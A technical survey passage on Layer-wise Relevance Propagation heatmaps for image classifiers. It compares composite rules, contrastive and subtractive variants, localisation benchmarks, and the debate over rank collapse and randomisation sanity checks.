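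The signed rule causes problems in the lower layers. Used in every layer, it amounts to gradient times input, and Samek and colleagues note that the number of jumps in the gradient of a ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) reports that on VGG-16 the map of the plain signed rule moved by a median of 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent for the z-plus map. The paper attributes the larger movement to the points where a ReLU switches on or off.

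A composite uses the signed epsilon rule only where few ReLU layers lie between the activations and the logit. In the dense layers of VGG-16, the rule assigns each activation of the last pooling layer a relevance equal to the activation times the gradient of the logit with respect to it. Only two ReLU layers separate these activations from the logit, so this gradient has far fewer discontinuities than the gradient with respect to the pixels.

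### A composite for VGG-16

The exact assignment of rules to layers varies. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016, last updated in 2019), a guide to implementing LRP, gives code that divides VGG-16 into four zones. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a simpler pattern that mainly distinguishes dense layers from convolutional ones.

| Part of VGG-16 | Montavon | Kohlbrenner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Three dense layers | Plain signed rule | Plain signed rule, or epsilon rule with a tiny epsilon |
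| Convolution blocks 4 and 5 | Epsilon rule with a large epsilon | Alpha-beta rule, alpha 1 or 2 |
| Convolution blocks 1 to 3, except the first layer | Gamma rule, gamma 0.25 | Alpha-beta rule, alpha 1 or 2 |
| First convolution | Bounded-input rule | Usually the flat or bounded-input rule |

In the dense layers, a tiny epsilon only prevents division by zero and leaves the plain signed rule practically unchanged. In the middle of the network, Montavon uses a larger epsilon, equal to a quarter of the root mean square of the layer's sums $z_j$. A neuron whose sum equals the root mean square then passes down 80 per cent of its relevance, while one with a tenth of that sum passes down only 29 per cent. Relevance therefore concentrates on strongly active neurons, but the pixel relevances no longer sum to the logit because epsilon absorbs the rest.

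The gamma rule reduces noise in the lower convolutions by giving positive weights more influence. If a neuron receives contributions of 100 and −99.9, the plain signed rule divides each by their sum, 0.1, which gives shares of 1,000 and −999. A gamma of 0.25 raises the positive contribution to 125 and the sum to 25.1, so the shares shrink to about 5 and −4. The alpha 2, beta 1 rule would give shares of 2 and −1, and the z-plus rule would give 1 and 0.

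Samek and colleagues show why this smooths the map. Write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, $R_i = a_i c_i$ and $R_j = a_j c_j$. Leaving out biases, the gamma rule then links the factors of neighbouring layers by

$$c_i = \sum_j (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)\,\frac{\max(0, z_j)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,c_j.$$

When gamma is zero, the fraction is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, as in the ordinary chain rule, so a slight change to the image can flip it from 0 to 1. When gamma is positive, the fraction rises gradually from zero as the neuron becomes active. It is only 0.004 for the neuron with contributions of 100 and −99.9, so a neuron that barely fires has little effect on the heatmap.

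The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance evenly among its inputs, ignoring activations and weights. In a convolution, this spreads the relevance over the patch of the image the neuron covers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues call the rule unsuitable for dense layers, where it would give every neuron the same value. Applying it to more of the lower convolutions makes the heatmap coarser, which some users prefer.

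Montavon's code treats max-pooling layers as average pooling in the backward pass, so relevance passes to several locations in each window instead of only to the one with the largest activation.

He demonstrates the composite on a street scene that VGG-16 classifies as a castle. The logit for "castle" is 11.0, while "street sign" and "traffic light" both score about 7.1. The heatmap for "castle" marks the outline of the castle in red. It marks a traffic sign and a roof on the left in blue, as evidence against the class. The calculation involves no other class, and the blue regions come from negative connections on the way down from the castle neuron.

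There is no agreed standard for which layers should use each rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, assigns gamma to the upper layers, and Nyiri and Gibaru allow either gamma or epsilon there. A large gamma in the upper layers would bring back much of the z-plus behaviour that the composite is meant to avoid. Nyiri and Gibaru also object that users have to adjust the parameters or mix the rules for each dataset.

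### The three-class example with a composite

The smallest composite for the three-class example uses the epsilon rule with epsilon near zero in the last layer and z-plus in the mixing layer. Dividing the contributions to the zebra logit (4, −2 and 4) by the logit of 6 gives the units relevances of 0.667, −0.333 and 0.667. The results below assume a starting relevance of 1.

| Class | On the units: composite | Pixel map: z-plus throughout | Pixel map: composite |
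|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.667, −0.333, 0.667 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 | 0.433, 0.233, 0.333 |
| Elephant | −0.333, 0.667, 0.667 | 0.300, 0.400, 0.300 | 0.233, 0.433, 0.333 |
| Sofa | 0, 0, 1 | 0.300, 0.300, 0.400 | 0.300, 0.300, 0.400 |

Each map still sums to 1. The gap between zebra and elephant at the first pixel doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, because the trunk now counts against the zebra rather than having no effect. The mixing layer shrinks the gap as much as before, and Sixt and colleagues found that composites in real networks also still converge in the convolutional layers. Grass keeps its relevance in the zebra's map, whereas SGLRP left it almost neutral.

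The zebra's map has no negative pixel, although the trunk unit has negative relevance. The mixing layer sends some of the positive relevance from stripes and grass to the trunk's pixel, where it outweighs the negative relevance. Stronger counterevidence would still show in the map. If the trunk's weight for the zebra were −3, the contributions would be 4, −6 and 4, and the map would be 0.7, −0.3 and 0.6 per unit. Z-plus would still return 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. So a composite can show evidence against a class at the pixels, but a map without negative pixels doesn't prove that there was no such evidence in the network.

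### Localisation on ImageNet and Pascal VOC

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared composites with uniform rules by measuring how much relevance fell on the labelled object. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007. The VOC images often contain objects of several classes, so the researchers made one map for each class in each image, roughly 15,000 maps in total. Every map explained a correct label, whether or not the network had predicted it.

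Their basic score, $\mu$, is the positive relevance inside the object's bounding box divided by all the positive relevance in the image. Large objects make this easy, since a box that fills the picture guarantees a perfect score. The weighted score therefore divides by the fraction of the image that the box covers:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\mathrm{in}}}{R_{\mathrm{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu\,\frac{S_{\mathrm{tot}}}{S_{\mathrm{in}}},$$

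where $S_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores a $\mu_w$ of 1.

Both scores assume that the networks rely on the object and not on its surroundings. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues replaced either the inside or the outside of each box with average colours. Covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the surroundings did, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, but a map that correctly highlights useful background still scores lower.

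| Method | VOC: $\mu_w$ | VOC: $\mu$ | ImageNet: $\mu_w$ | ImageNet: $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, flat rule at input | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, alpha 2 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite, alpha 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha 1, flat rule at input | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Uniform alpha 2, beta 1 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
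| Uniform z-plus | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Uniform plain signed rule | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On VOC, replacing z-plus in the dense layers with the signed rule raises $\mu_w$ by 79 per cent, from 1.486 to 2.664. On ImageNet, the same change raises it by only 6 per cent. This difference is expected if the composite mainly improves class discrimination, because a map that always highlights the foreground loses little of its score when an image has only one labelled object.

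Applied uniformly, the plain signed rule beats z-plus on VOC, where several classes share an image and the network is shallow, but loses to it on ImageNet, where the network, VGG-16, is deeper. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor result on ImageNet to the greater depth. Composites outscore both uniform rules on $\mu_w$ in both settings, which is good evidence for using different rules in different layers.

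Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods, but on the unweighted ImageNet score, only the composite with alpha 2 and the flat rule scores higher than uniform z-plus and uniform alpha 2, beta 1. The other three composites score lower than both. The advantage on ImageNet is for small objects. When the bounding box covers at most a quarter of the image, the best composite puts 39.7 per cent of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 33.2 per cent for uniform alpha 2, beta 1.

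Neither score counts negative relevance. A composite map for "cat" scores higher if it assigns no positive relevance to the dog, but marking the dog as evidence against the cat doesn't raise the score further. Kohlbrenner and colleagues rely on example images for their claim that composites assign negative relevance precisely to contradicting features.

The main example is a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog. Uniform z-plus, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution all highlight much the same areas for either animal when applied to VGG-16. The plain signed rule does too. It avoids rank collapse, but the fine positive and negative spots in its maps make any difference between the classes hard to see, so keeping the signs is not enough to produce a readable map.

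The composites highlight the requested animal and mark contradicting regions in blue. Kohlbrenner and colleagues drew three versions, with the flat rule in no layer, in the three lowest convolutions, and in every convolution and pooling layer. The maps range from details of the cat's fur to a coarse patch over the cat. The coarsest version spreads relevance evenly through its lower layers, regardless of what the network detected, but it still highlights the right animal, while z-plus in every layer does not. The signed rule in the dense layers must therefore supply the distinction between cat and dog.

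VGG-16 did this even though each of its training images had only one label. As Kohlbrenner and colleagues put it, the model had learned that a dog is not a cat.

### CLEVR-XAI

A later benchmark from the same research institute found no such advantage. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain background, and questions about them. A typical question is what material the small cyan sphere is made of. Because the scenes are generated, the pixels of the object in question are known and can serve as a mask to compare with the heatmap. The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that may involve several.

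The network under test, a Relation Network, extracts features with four convolutions and pairs locations in the feature map. It feeds each pair and an encoding of the question through four dense layers, sums the results over all pairs, and passes this sum through three more dense layers to choose one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly.

The study scores each heatmap on mass accuracy, the fraction of its relevance inside the mask, and rank accuracy, the fraction of the mask that its strongest pixels fill. On simple questions, the best LRP configuration used the z-plus rule in every hidden layer and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. It scored 0.85 for mass accuracy and 0.72 for rank accuracy, compared with 0.43 and 0.31 for gradient times input.

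Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results. The two configurations performed equally well on questions about colour, whose answer can only come from the object itself. Extending the epsilon rule to all the dense layers, including those that process pairs of locations, made the maps consistently worse, and using it everywhere made them very poor. The quality of the maps evidently depends on how far down the network the epsilon rule extends, so using it in all dense layers is not a safe general recommendation.

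This result is weak evidence about class discrimination, because every heatmap explains the answer the network gave. The question selects the object by changing the activations in the forward pass. The z-plus shares depend on those activations, so the map can follow the question even if it would look the same for the answers "rubber" and "metal". A test of class discrimination would hold the image and question fixed and compare maps for different answers.

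The same limitation applies to the paper's reply to Sixt and colleagues. The paper reports that convergence did not appear to harm the explanations of this 12-layer network, and suggests that the effect may dominate only in much deeper networks. But a converged map still depends on the image and the question, so it can be accurate for the predicted answer even if it has lost all information about which answer it was meant to explain.

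The paper also questions whether class discrimination is worth pursuing in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Such a network detects every important feature in the image regardless of class, and only its output layer combines the features into separate class scores, so similar heatmaps for different classes are to be expected. The paper says discrimination may be a "slightly overstated goal" for these networks, though a reasonable one for networks that assign several labels.

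This explains why the maps have much in common, but it doesn't justify making them identical. The output layer's weights are also part of the network, and they determine which detected features count for or against each class. The cat and dog maps show that VGG-16 has this information despite its single-label training.

### Searching for the parameters

EVO-LRP chooses parameters by automatic search instead of by hand. Its algorithm, CMA-ES, draws candidate settings from a normal distribution, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues ran the search on 64 ImageNet images with 100 candidates per round and up to 300 rounds, then tested the resulting settings on VGG-16 with the ImageNet validation set.

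The search in their main experiments uses the same rule in every layer and varies only its parameter between layers, so with the alpha-beta rule each layer gets its own alpha. The search can optimise a map for faithfulness (how well relevance predicts the effect of masking features), sparseness or stability under small changes to the image.

| Rule | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Sensitivity to small changes |
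|---|---|---|---|
| Plain signed rule, untuned | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| Epsilon rule, tuned | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Alpha-beta rule, tuned | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |

Higher is better in the first two columns and lower in the last. The tuned alpha-beta rule is far more stable than either signed rule, which fits the developers' reason for avoiding signed rules in deep networks. The faithfulness figures are harder to trust. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues define the score as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1.

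They also searched for composites, letting both the rule and its parameter vary between layers. These didn't consistently beat a single tuned rule, and they took a lot of computation to tune because there were so many possible combinations. This is evidence against finding composites by blind search, but not against the composites that LRP's developers designed by hand, which the comparison leaves out. None of the three scores rewards class discrimination either, so the search didn't select for rules that provide it.

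Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues think the developers' reasons for assigning rules to layers are plausible but not rigorously validated. The VOC results do support using different rules in dense and convolutional layers, but they don't test Montavon's finer division, which uses epsilon in the two upper convolution blocks and gamma in the three lower ones.

To show what belongs to one class, EVO-LRP falls back on subtraction. It takes the average map over all classes away from the map of the target. If every class starts with the same relevance, this is CLRP1 again, apart from keeping the negative values. Subtracting the average over all $N$ classes, target included, gives

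$$M_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n M_n = \frac{N-1}{N}\left(M_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq t} M_n\right),$$

and for 1,000 classes the factor in front is 0.999.

After the subtraction, the map for "wine bottle" marks the bottle as positive and a loaf of bread beside it as negative, while the map for "French loaf" highlights the bread. In another photograph, the map for "bookshop" highlights shelves and books, although the network gave that class a score of only 0.008. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues attribute this class separation to the optimisation. However, they show no maps from untuned rules with the same subtraction, and Gu and colleagues had obtained similar separation in 2018 without tuning.

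*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* offers another alternative to assigning rules by layer, including a rule that balances positive and negative contributions neuron by neuron, according to the activation. With this rule, VGG-16 kept its prediction for 47 per cent of photographs when only the most relevant 10 per cent of pixels remained on a blurred background, compared with 41 per cent when alpha was fixed at 1 and beta at 0. These maps explain the predicted class, so it remains unclear whether the rule helps to tell classes apart.

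### Residual networks and transformers

Composites work less well on residual networks. Samek and colleagues applied the developers' composite to VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and removed pixels in order of relevance. The class score fell faster on VGG-16, so its heatmaps identified the important pixels better. They attribute this to VGG-16's ordinary pooling layers, which suit relevance propagation better than the strided convolutions that ResNet-50 uses to shrink its feature maps. The ResNet-50 heatmaps were also busier, averaging 2,928 bytes as compressed images, compared with 1,828 for VGG-16.

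Recipes based on layer type have a further problem with ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer. A composite that reserves the signed rule for dense layers would apply it once and then use a positive-weighted rule for dozens of convolutions. Montavon's recipe for VGG-16 avoids this dependence on layer type by continuing with a signed rule through the upper convolutions. The VGG-16 results don't settle how far down a signed rule should extend in a residual network.

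*Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that two of a vision transformer's operations break conservation. Layer normalisation rescales each patch's features using their own mean and variance, and attention mixes patches using weights computed from the image. Neither is a fixed weighted sum, so the usual rules don't apply directly, and this problem arises before one can choose between signed and positive rules.

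Conservative propagation and DAVE treat the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants and pass relevance only through the values that attention mixes. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, so it can credit a patch for directing attention elsewhere. For the ordinary linear layers, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that the epsilon rule works well for language, while the alpha-beta and gamma rules are better suited to the convolutions in image networks. Vision transformers process images largely without convolutions, so the case for giving more weight to positive contributions in the lower layers needs new evidence in these models.

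## Does subtraction undo the collapse or hide it?

Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive LRP, contrastive excitation backpropagation and the composite rule all make heatmaps depend more on the class. They object that none of these methods changes the positive-only layers further down. Those layers still drive every starting relevance towards the same map, so the last layers of the network, which decide the prediction, have little effect on the heatmap. On this view, subtraction makes a small remaining difference visible but leaves the method as unfaithful to the network as before.

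### Three tests of convergence

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on 200 validation images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutions and two dense layers. The random-logit test keeps the network and image fixed and changes the class. It produced the structural similarity scores close to 1 for z-plus and the other converging methods.

The layer randomisation test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output downwards. The weights hold what the network has learned, so a useful explanation should change when they change. For example, the gradient of the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation.

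Sixt and colleagues used the cumulative version and compared each new map with the original by structural similarity. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the z-plus map, so they also compared the inverted map and kept the higher score. The converging methods still scored close to 1 after randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods with unmodified gradients do respond to randomised weights, as does DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input.

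The third test, cosine similarity convergence, leaves the weights alone and randomises the relevance. It replaces the relevance at a chosen layer with a random vector, drawn from a normal distribution, and propagates it down as usual. It then does the same with a second random vector and compares the two results $a$ and $b$ at every layer below:

$$s_{\cos}(a, b) = \frac{a^T b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

If the layers in between have collapsed to rank 1, both results are multiples of the same picture and the cosine is 1, or −1 if the multiples have opposite signs. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths through each network. Sixt and colleagues could have compared the two largest singular values of the whole matrix product instead, but that matrix is very large, so this would take a lot of computation.

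Every method tested reached a median cosine of at least 0.99, except the plain signed rule, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, alpha 5, beta 4, which converged less strongly. For z-plus, the median was within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer CIFAR network. This counts against the CLEVR-XAI study's suggestion that convergence may dominate only in networks much deeper than 12 layers.

In convolutional layers, the test compares the channels at each location separately. A cosine near 1 means the mix of channels at a location no longer depends on the starting relevance, although the amount of relevance each location receives may still depend on it. A high cosine is therefore strong evidence that the fine detail is fixed, but weaker evidence that two classes will have the same map.

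Propagating more negative relevance is not an easy fix. Sixt and colleagues included alpha 5, beta 4 because their simulated matrix chains had stopped converging once the negative part was weighted heavily enough. This setting produced noisier maps on VGG-16 and still converged considerably on ResNet-50. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* similarly reports that too high a beta made the maps less faithful on ResNet-50 and two newer networks, one of them a transformer.

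DeepLIFT avoids convergence because positive and negative relevance interact. It tracks them separately, but a negative weight moves relevance from one to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the two became independent chains and both converged.

### The verdicts on each remedy

Sixt and colleagues measured the composite rule directly. On VGG-16, the cosine stays low through the dense layers, where the signed rule applies, and starts to rise in the convolutional layers. Randomizing the weights changes the heatmaps, but mostly by locally brightening or dimming the same image structure. The dense layers can rescale coarse regions but can't make the lower layers highlight different details.

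On ResNet-50, the composite doesn't prevent global convergence. The network averages each channel over the last 7×7 grid before its only dense layer, so every location receives the same gradient vector in the backward pass. The overlapping convolutions in earlier layers then mix relevance across the grid.

Sixt and colleagues compare the result of contrastive LRP to the faint difference between VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and conclude that the convergence remains. Their formula replaces Gu and colleagues' even split with the rivals' own logits, so after normalisation rival $n$ has the weight

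$$\frac{z_n}{\sum_{k \ne t} z_k}.$$

Logits can be negative, so some rivals may get weights with the wrong sign, and if the rivals' logits sum to nearly zero, the weights become very large. The even split has neither problem. But both versions use the same matrices below the output, so the choice of weights doesn't affect the claim that those matrices converge.

For contrastive excitation backpropagation, Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the reversed-weight version of the last layer introduces negative entries. They predict that adding more dense layers beneath that layer would make the maps globally insensitive to the class again. They base this prediction and their conclusion about contrastive LRP on the formulas, and publish no cosine curves for either method.

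They name relative attributing propagation (RAP) among the methods they left out, and they don't discuss softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP). Nobody seems to have published cosine curves for either method since. Separate curves for SGLRP would add little, because the test replaces the relevance with random vectors, so a method that changes only the starting relevance must score exactly the same as its propagation rule. Putting the softmax gradient on the output neurons, as Iwana and colleagues did, therefore leaves the z-plus cosine curves unchanged, and so does the even split used by Gu and colleagues.

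The cosine test therefore can't show whether subtraction works, because it measures the matrices, which subtraction doesn't change. Measuring RAP would be more informative, because RAP changes the matrices themselves and its uniform shift gives them negative entries.

### What cancels when the starting relevance sums to zero

Let $P$ be the product of the z-plus share matrices from some layer down to the pixels. Each matrix conserves relevance, so its columns sum to 1, and so do the columns of $P$. With $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, this is

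$$\mathbf{1}^T P = \mathbf{1}^T.$$

Now let $c$ be the map towards which all classes converge, scaled so that its pixels sum to 1. One can split $P$ into a part that gives this map for every class and a remainder $E$:

$$P = c\,\mathbf{1}^T + E, \qquad \mathbf{1}^T E = 0.$$

For a starting relevance $v$, the heatmap is then

$$P v = c\,(\mathbf{1}^T v) + E v.$$

The bracket is the sum of the starting relevance. In plain LRP it equals the logit, so the shared picture $c$ appears at full strength and the class-specific part $Ev$ is a small addition. In SGLRP and the version of contrastive LRP that uses the rival classes (CLRP1), the starting relevance sums to zero, so the shared picture cancels exactly and only $Ev$ remains, however far the collapse has gone. The version of contrastive LRP that reverses the target's weights (CLRP2) and contrastive excitation backpropagation reach a zero sum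 one layer below the output, with the same effect.

A mixing layer in the three-class example leaves one fifth of the relevance in place and spreads the rest in fixed proportions:

$$A v = 0.2\,v + \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.3 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} (\mathbf{1}^T v).$$

If $v$ sums to zero, the second term is zero and the layer multiplies $v$ by 0.2. Ten extra mixing layers multiply the contrast by $0.2^{10}$, or about one ten-millionth. The zebra's maps follow, given per unit of starting relevance on the zebra.

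| Method | One mixing layer | Eleven mixing layers | Eleven layers, largest value set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.250 | 1, 1, 0.67 |
| Composite | 0.433, 0.233, 0.333 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.250 | 1, 1, 0.67 |
| CLRP1 | 0.100, −0.050, −0.050 | (1.02, −0.51, −0.51) × 10⁻⁸ | 1, −0.50, −0.50 |
| SGLRP | 0.100, −0.098, −0.002 | (1.02, −1.01, −0.02) × 10⁻⁸ | 1, −0.98, −0.02 |

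The composite and z-plus produce the same map because the composite's starting relevance still sums to the logit and the shared picture remains. Normalising for display doesn't help either of them, but it restores CLRP1 and SGLRP to full contrast.

This supports much of Sixt and colleagues' argument. The matrices still collapse, and the class-specific relevance is a hundred-millionth of what the method started with. A reader who sees only the normalised map can't tell whether the difference between the classes is large or minute. The contrast in a CLRP map therefore doesn't measure how strongly the unsubtracted explanation depended on the class.

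But a small difference can still be real. In the argument against z-plus, two maps count as the same explanation if they differ only in brightness. By that standard, the contrastive maps with one layer and with eleven are the same explanation. The prediction about dense layers also fails in this example, because adding ten of them leaves the normalised contrast unchanged. Whether the prediction holds in a trained network depends on what the layers do to the remainder.

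### How the remainder can fail

The mixing layer in the example shrinks every zero-sum vector by the same factor, which is unusually favorable for subtraction. Suppose instead that its three columns of shares were (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The layer would then halve a difference between the first two positions, but shrink a difference between the third position and the first two together to a tenth of its size.

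On the three units, the CLRP1 values are 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25 for the zebra and −0.25, 0.5 and −0.25 for the elephant. After five such layers, the normalised zebra map is almost exactly 1, −1 and 0, and the elephant's is its negative, so the evidence about grass has disappeared. If one direction dominated the remainder in this way in a network with 1,000 classes, most classes would end up with one of two maps, each the negative of the other.

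This would be a second collapse, and subtraction would not prevent it. The rank-1 theorem doesn't determine whether it happens, because the remainder has entries of both signs. The collapse is evidently incomplete below the first dense layer of VGG-16, where Gu and colleagues' contrastive maps for different neurons picked out different toys. Drawing random starting vectors that sum to zero would be a small change to the cosine test and would let it measure this collapse properly. If the results still aligned, the sceptics would be right about subtracted maps as well as plain ones.

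Exact cancellation also requires exact conservation. Suppose a bias in the first mixing layer of the original example absorbs 1 per cent of the stripes unit's relevance. The zebra's CLRP1 relevance now sums to −0.005 instead of zero, which adds a faint negative copy of the shared picture to the map. This copy doesn't shrink with depth, but the contrast shrinks by a factor of five per layer. After three more mixing layers every pixel is negative, so clipping leaves a blank map.

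Implementations avoid this by ignoring biases in the backward pass. Dividing each map by its own sum before subtracting, as Sixt and colleagues do, would also remove the leftover shared picture. Rounding is harder to avoid. Single-precision numbers are accurate to about one part in 17 million, so in the eleven-layer example the rounding errors could be a noticeable fraction of the contrast. Normalisation would enlarge both.

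The third weakness concerns fine detail. Convolutions tend to converge separately at each location before they converge across the whole image. Suppose the relevance that enters location $x$ of some feature map always produces the same small picture $c_x$ at the pixels, whatever its mix of channels. If $s_x$ is the total relevance at that location, then

$$P v \approx \sum_x s_x\, c_x.$$

Subtraction makes the totals $s_x$ sum to zero over the image, but each one can still be positive or negative. Subtraction can't change the pictures $c_x$. A contrastive map would then be a coarse, signed map of the class evidence, with fixed local detail from the lower layers. Sixt and colleagues found the same limit for the composite on VGG-16.

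Sharp outlines in such a map would be weak evidence that the network used those outlines. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier work in which ImageNet networks relied more on texture than shape, classifying a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin as an elephant. Yet the maps from modified backpropagation methods mostly show contours.

Local convergence would also explain why contrastive LRP separates a zebra from the elephant beside it but is less effective at separating two species of bird. The zebra and the elephant are in different places, so their totals $s_x$ differ clearly. The evidence for both bird species lies on the same bird, so a method that can only brighten or dim fixed patches distinguishes them less clearly.

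### Objections to the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to develop LRP, dispute how much a randomisation test can show. They start from conflicting test results on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly on tests that randomise the weights, but do clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on tests that replace the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies.

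Part of the conflict comes from the similarity score. Structural similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of independent noise have zero covariance, so the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The gradient of a deep network resembles noise and may pass the test for that reason alone.

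A blank map can pass a layer-randomisation test as easily as a noisy one. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) keeps a pixel with positive relevance only if no other class scores higher there, and a pixel with negative relevance only if no other class scores lower. When any layer was randomised, applying this rule to gradient times input left an almost blank map, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird. A blank map may be reasonable for a network that no longer recognises anything, but passing the test doesn't show that it is.

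The same paper describes a competitive LRP, which it also abbreviates to CLRP. Competition would work badly with collapsed z-plus maps. If each class starts from its own logit, the maps differ mainly in brightness, so the class with the highest logit would win nearly every pixel. Contrastive LRP avoids this by giving the target and its rivals equal total relevance.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier on top of them can respond to it, so the lake should be irrelevant whether the classifier is trained or random. When they randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, lake and grass remained irrelevant, and the outlines of a fish and a golf ball remained visible.

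Strongly active channels also tend to matter whatever weights follow them. Suppose two groups of activations feed a neuron through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in the other. Binder and colleagues use the tail of a Cauchy distribution to bound the chance that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one when the stronger group's contribution is positive. For $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, the bound is about 3 per cent. It rises to 25 per cent if the weaker group has 100 times as many members, so the argument is less convincing where small activations are numerous.

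In residual networks, skip connections carry the signal around the randomised weights. Binder and colleagues randomised one of the last convolutions of ResNet-34 and found that the logits before and after were still clearly correlated. The LRP map barely changed because most of the relevance went through the skip connection, and only the relevance through the randomised path changed.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they don't overturn the verdict on z-plus. Binder and colleagues themselves accept randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the explanation at all. The random-logit and cosine tests also keep the trained network intact, so their results can't be due to large activations or skip connections in a randomised network. Noise may lower some methods' similarity scores in the random-logit test, but it can't explain why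 z-plus scores close to 1.

### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a different explanation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They group z-plus with guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which blocks weak contributions during the backward pass. All three filter out terms that would make the backward signal point away from the layer's activations. They argue that the result reconstructs the input information the network used and should not be read as a score for each pixel.

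In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, a ReLU neuron is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. The ordinary gradient adds some of the active neurons' weight vectors and subtracts others. A filtering rule keeps only the vectors that the gradient adds. Zheng and colleagues prove that the sum of these vectors points along the input in the limit of many neurons, if the weights are spread evenly in all directions. They also show, under further assumptions, that a signal already aligned with the hidden activations gives a better-aligned result one layer down.

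On this account, random weights in the upper layers don't disturb the map because they also align, but removing weights should disturb it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by keeping only 0.25 per cent of the inputs to a dense layer, or only the first row and column of each convolution kernel, and the maps lost much of their content. They consider this evidence against rank collapse, which they take to predict that no change to the upper weights can affect the map.

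That reading of rank collapse is too strong. If a dense layer keeps only a few of its inputs, relevance can enter the convolutions at only a few locations. Convolutions converge locally first, so the other locations can also disappear from the map under Sixt and colleagues' account. The experiment shows that the upper layers can affect where relevance goes, as the composite results had already shown.

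Zheng and colleagues also tested Binder and colleagues' argument about large activations. They started the backward pass from only the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations, then from the smallest 10 per cent of the non-zero ones. The two maps differed when the pass started from low layers but were practically the same when it started from high layers, so the size of the activations isn't what preserves the map. For z-plus, rank collapse also predicts that different starting vectors will give practically the same map.

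The alignment account has the advantage of covering guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which aren't products of non-negative matrices. Zheng and colleagues tested no contrastive method, but their account suggests that subtraction removes a picture of the input information in use to show how the classes differ.

### Singular values

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* proves that, for z-plus, no singular value of a layer's share matrix exceeds $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the number of upper neurons. Unlike the corresponding bound for the gradient, this bound doesn't depend on the size of the trained weights. The paper treats this as a form of robustness and as the explanation for LRP's low sensitivity to randomised weights.

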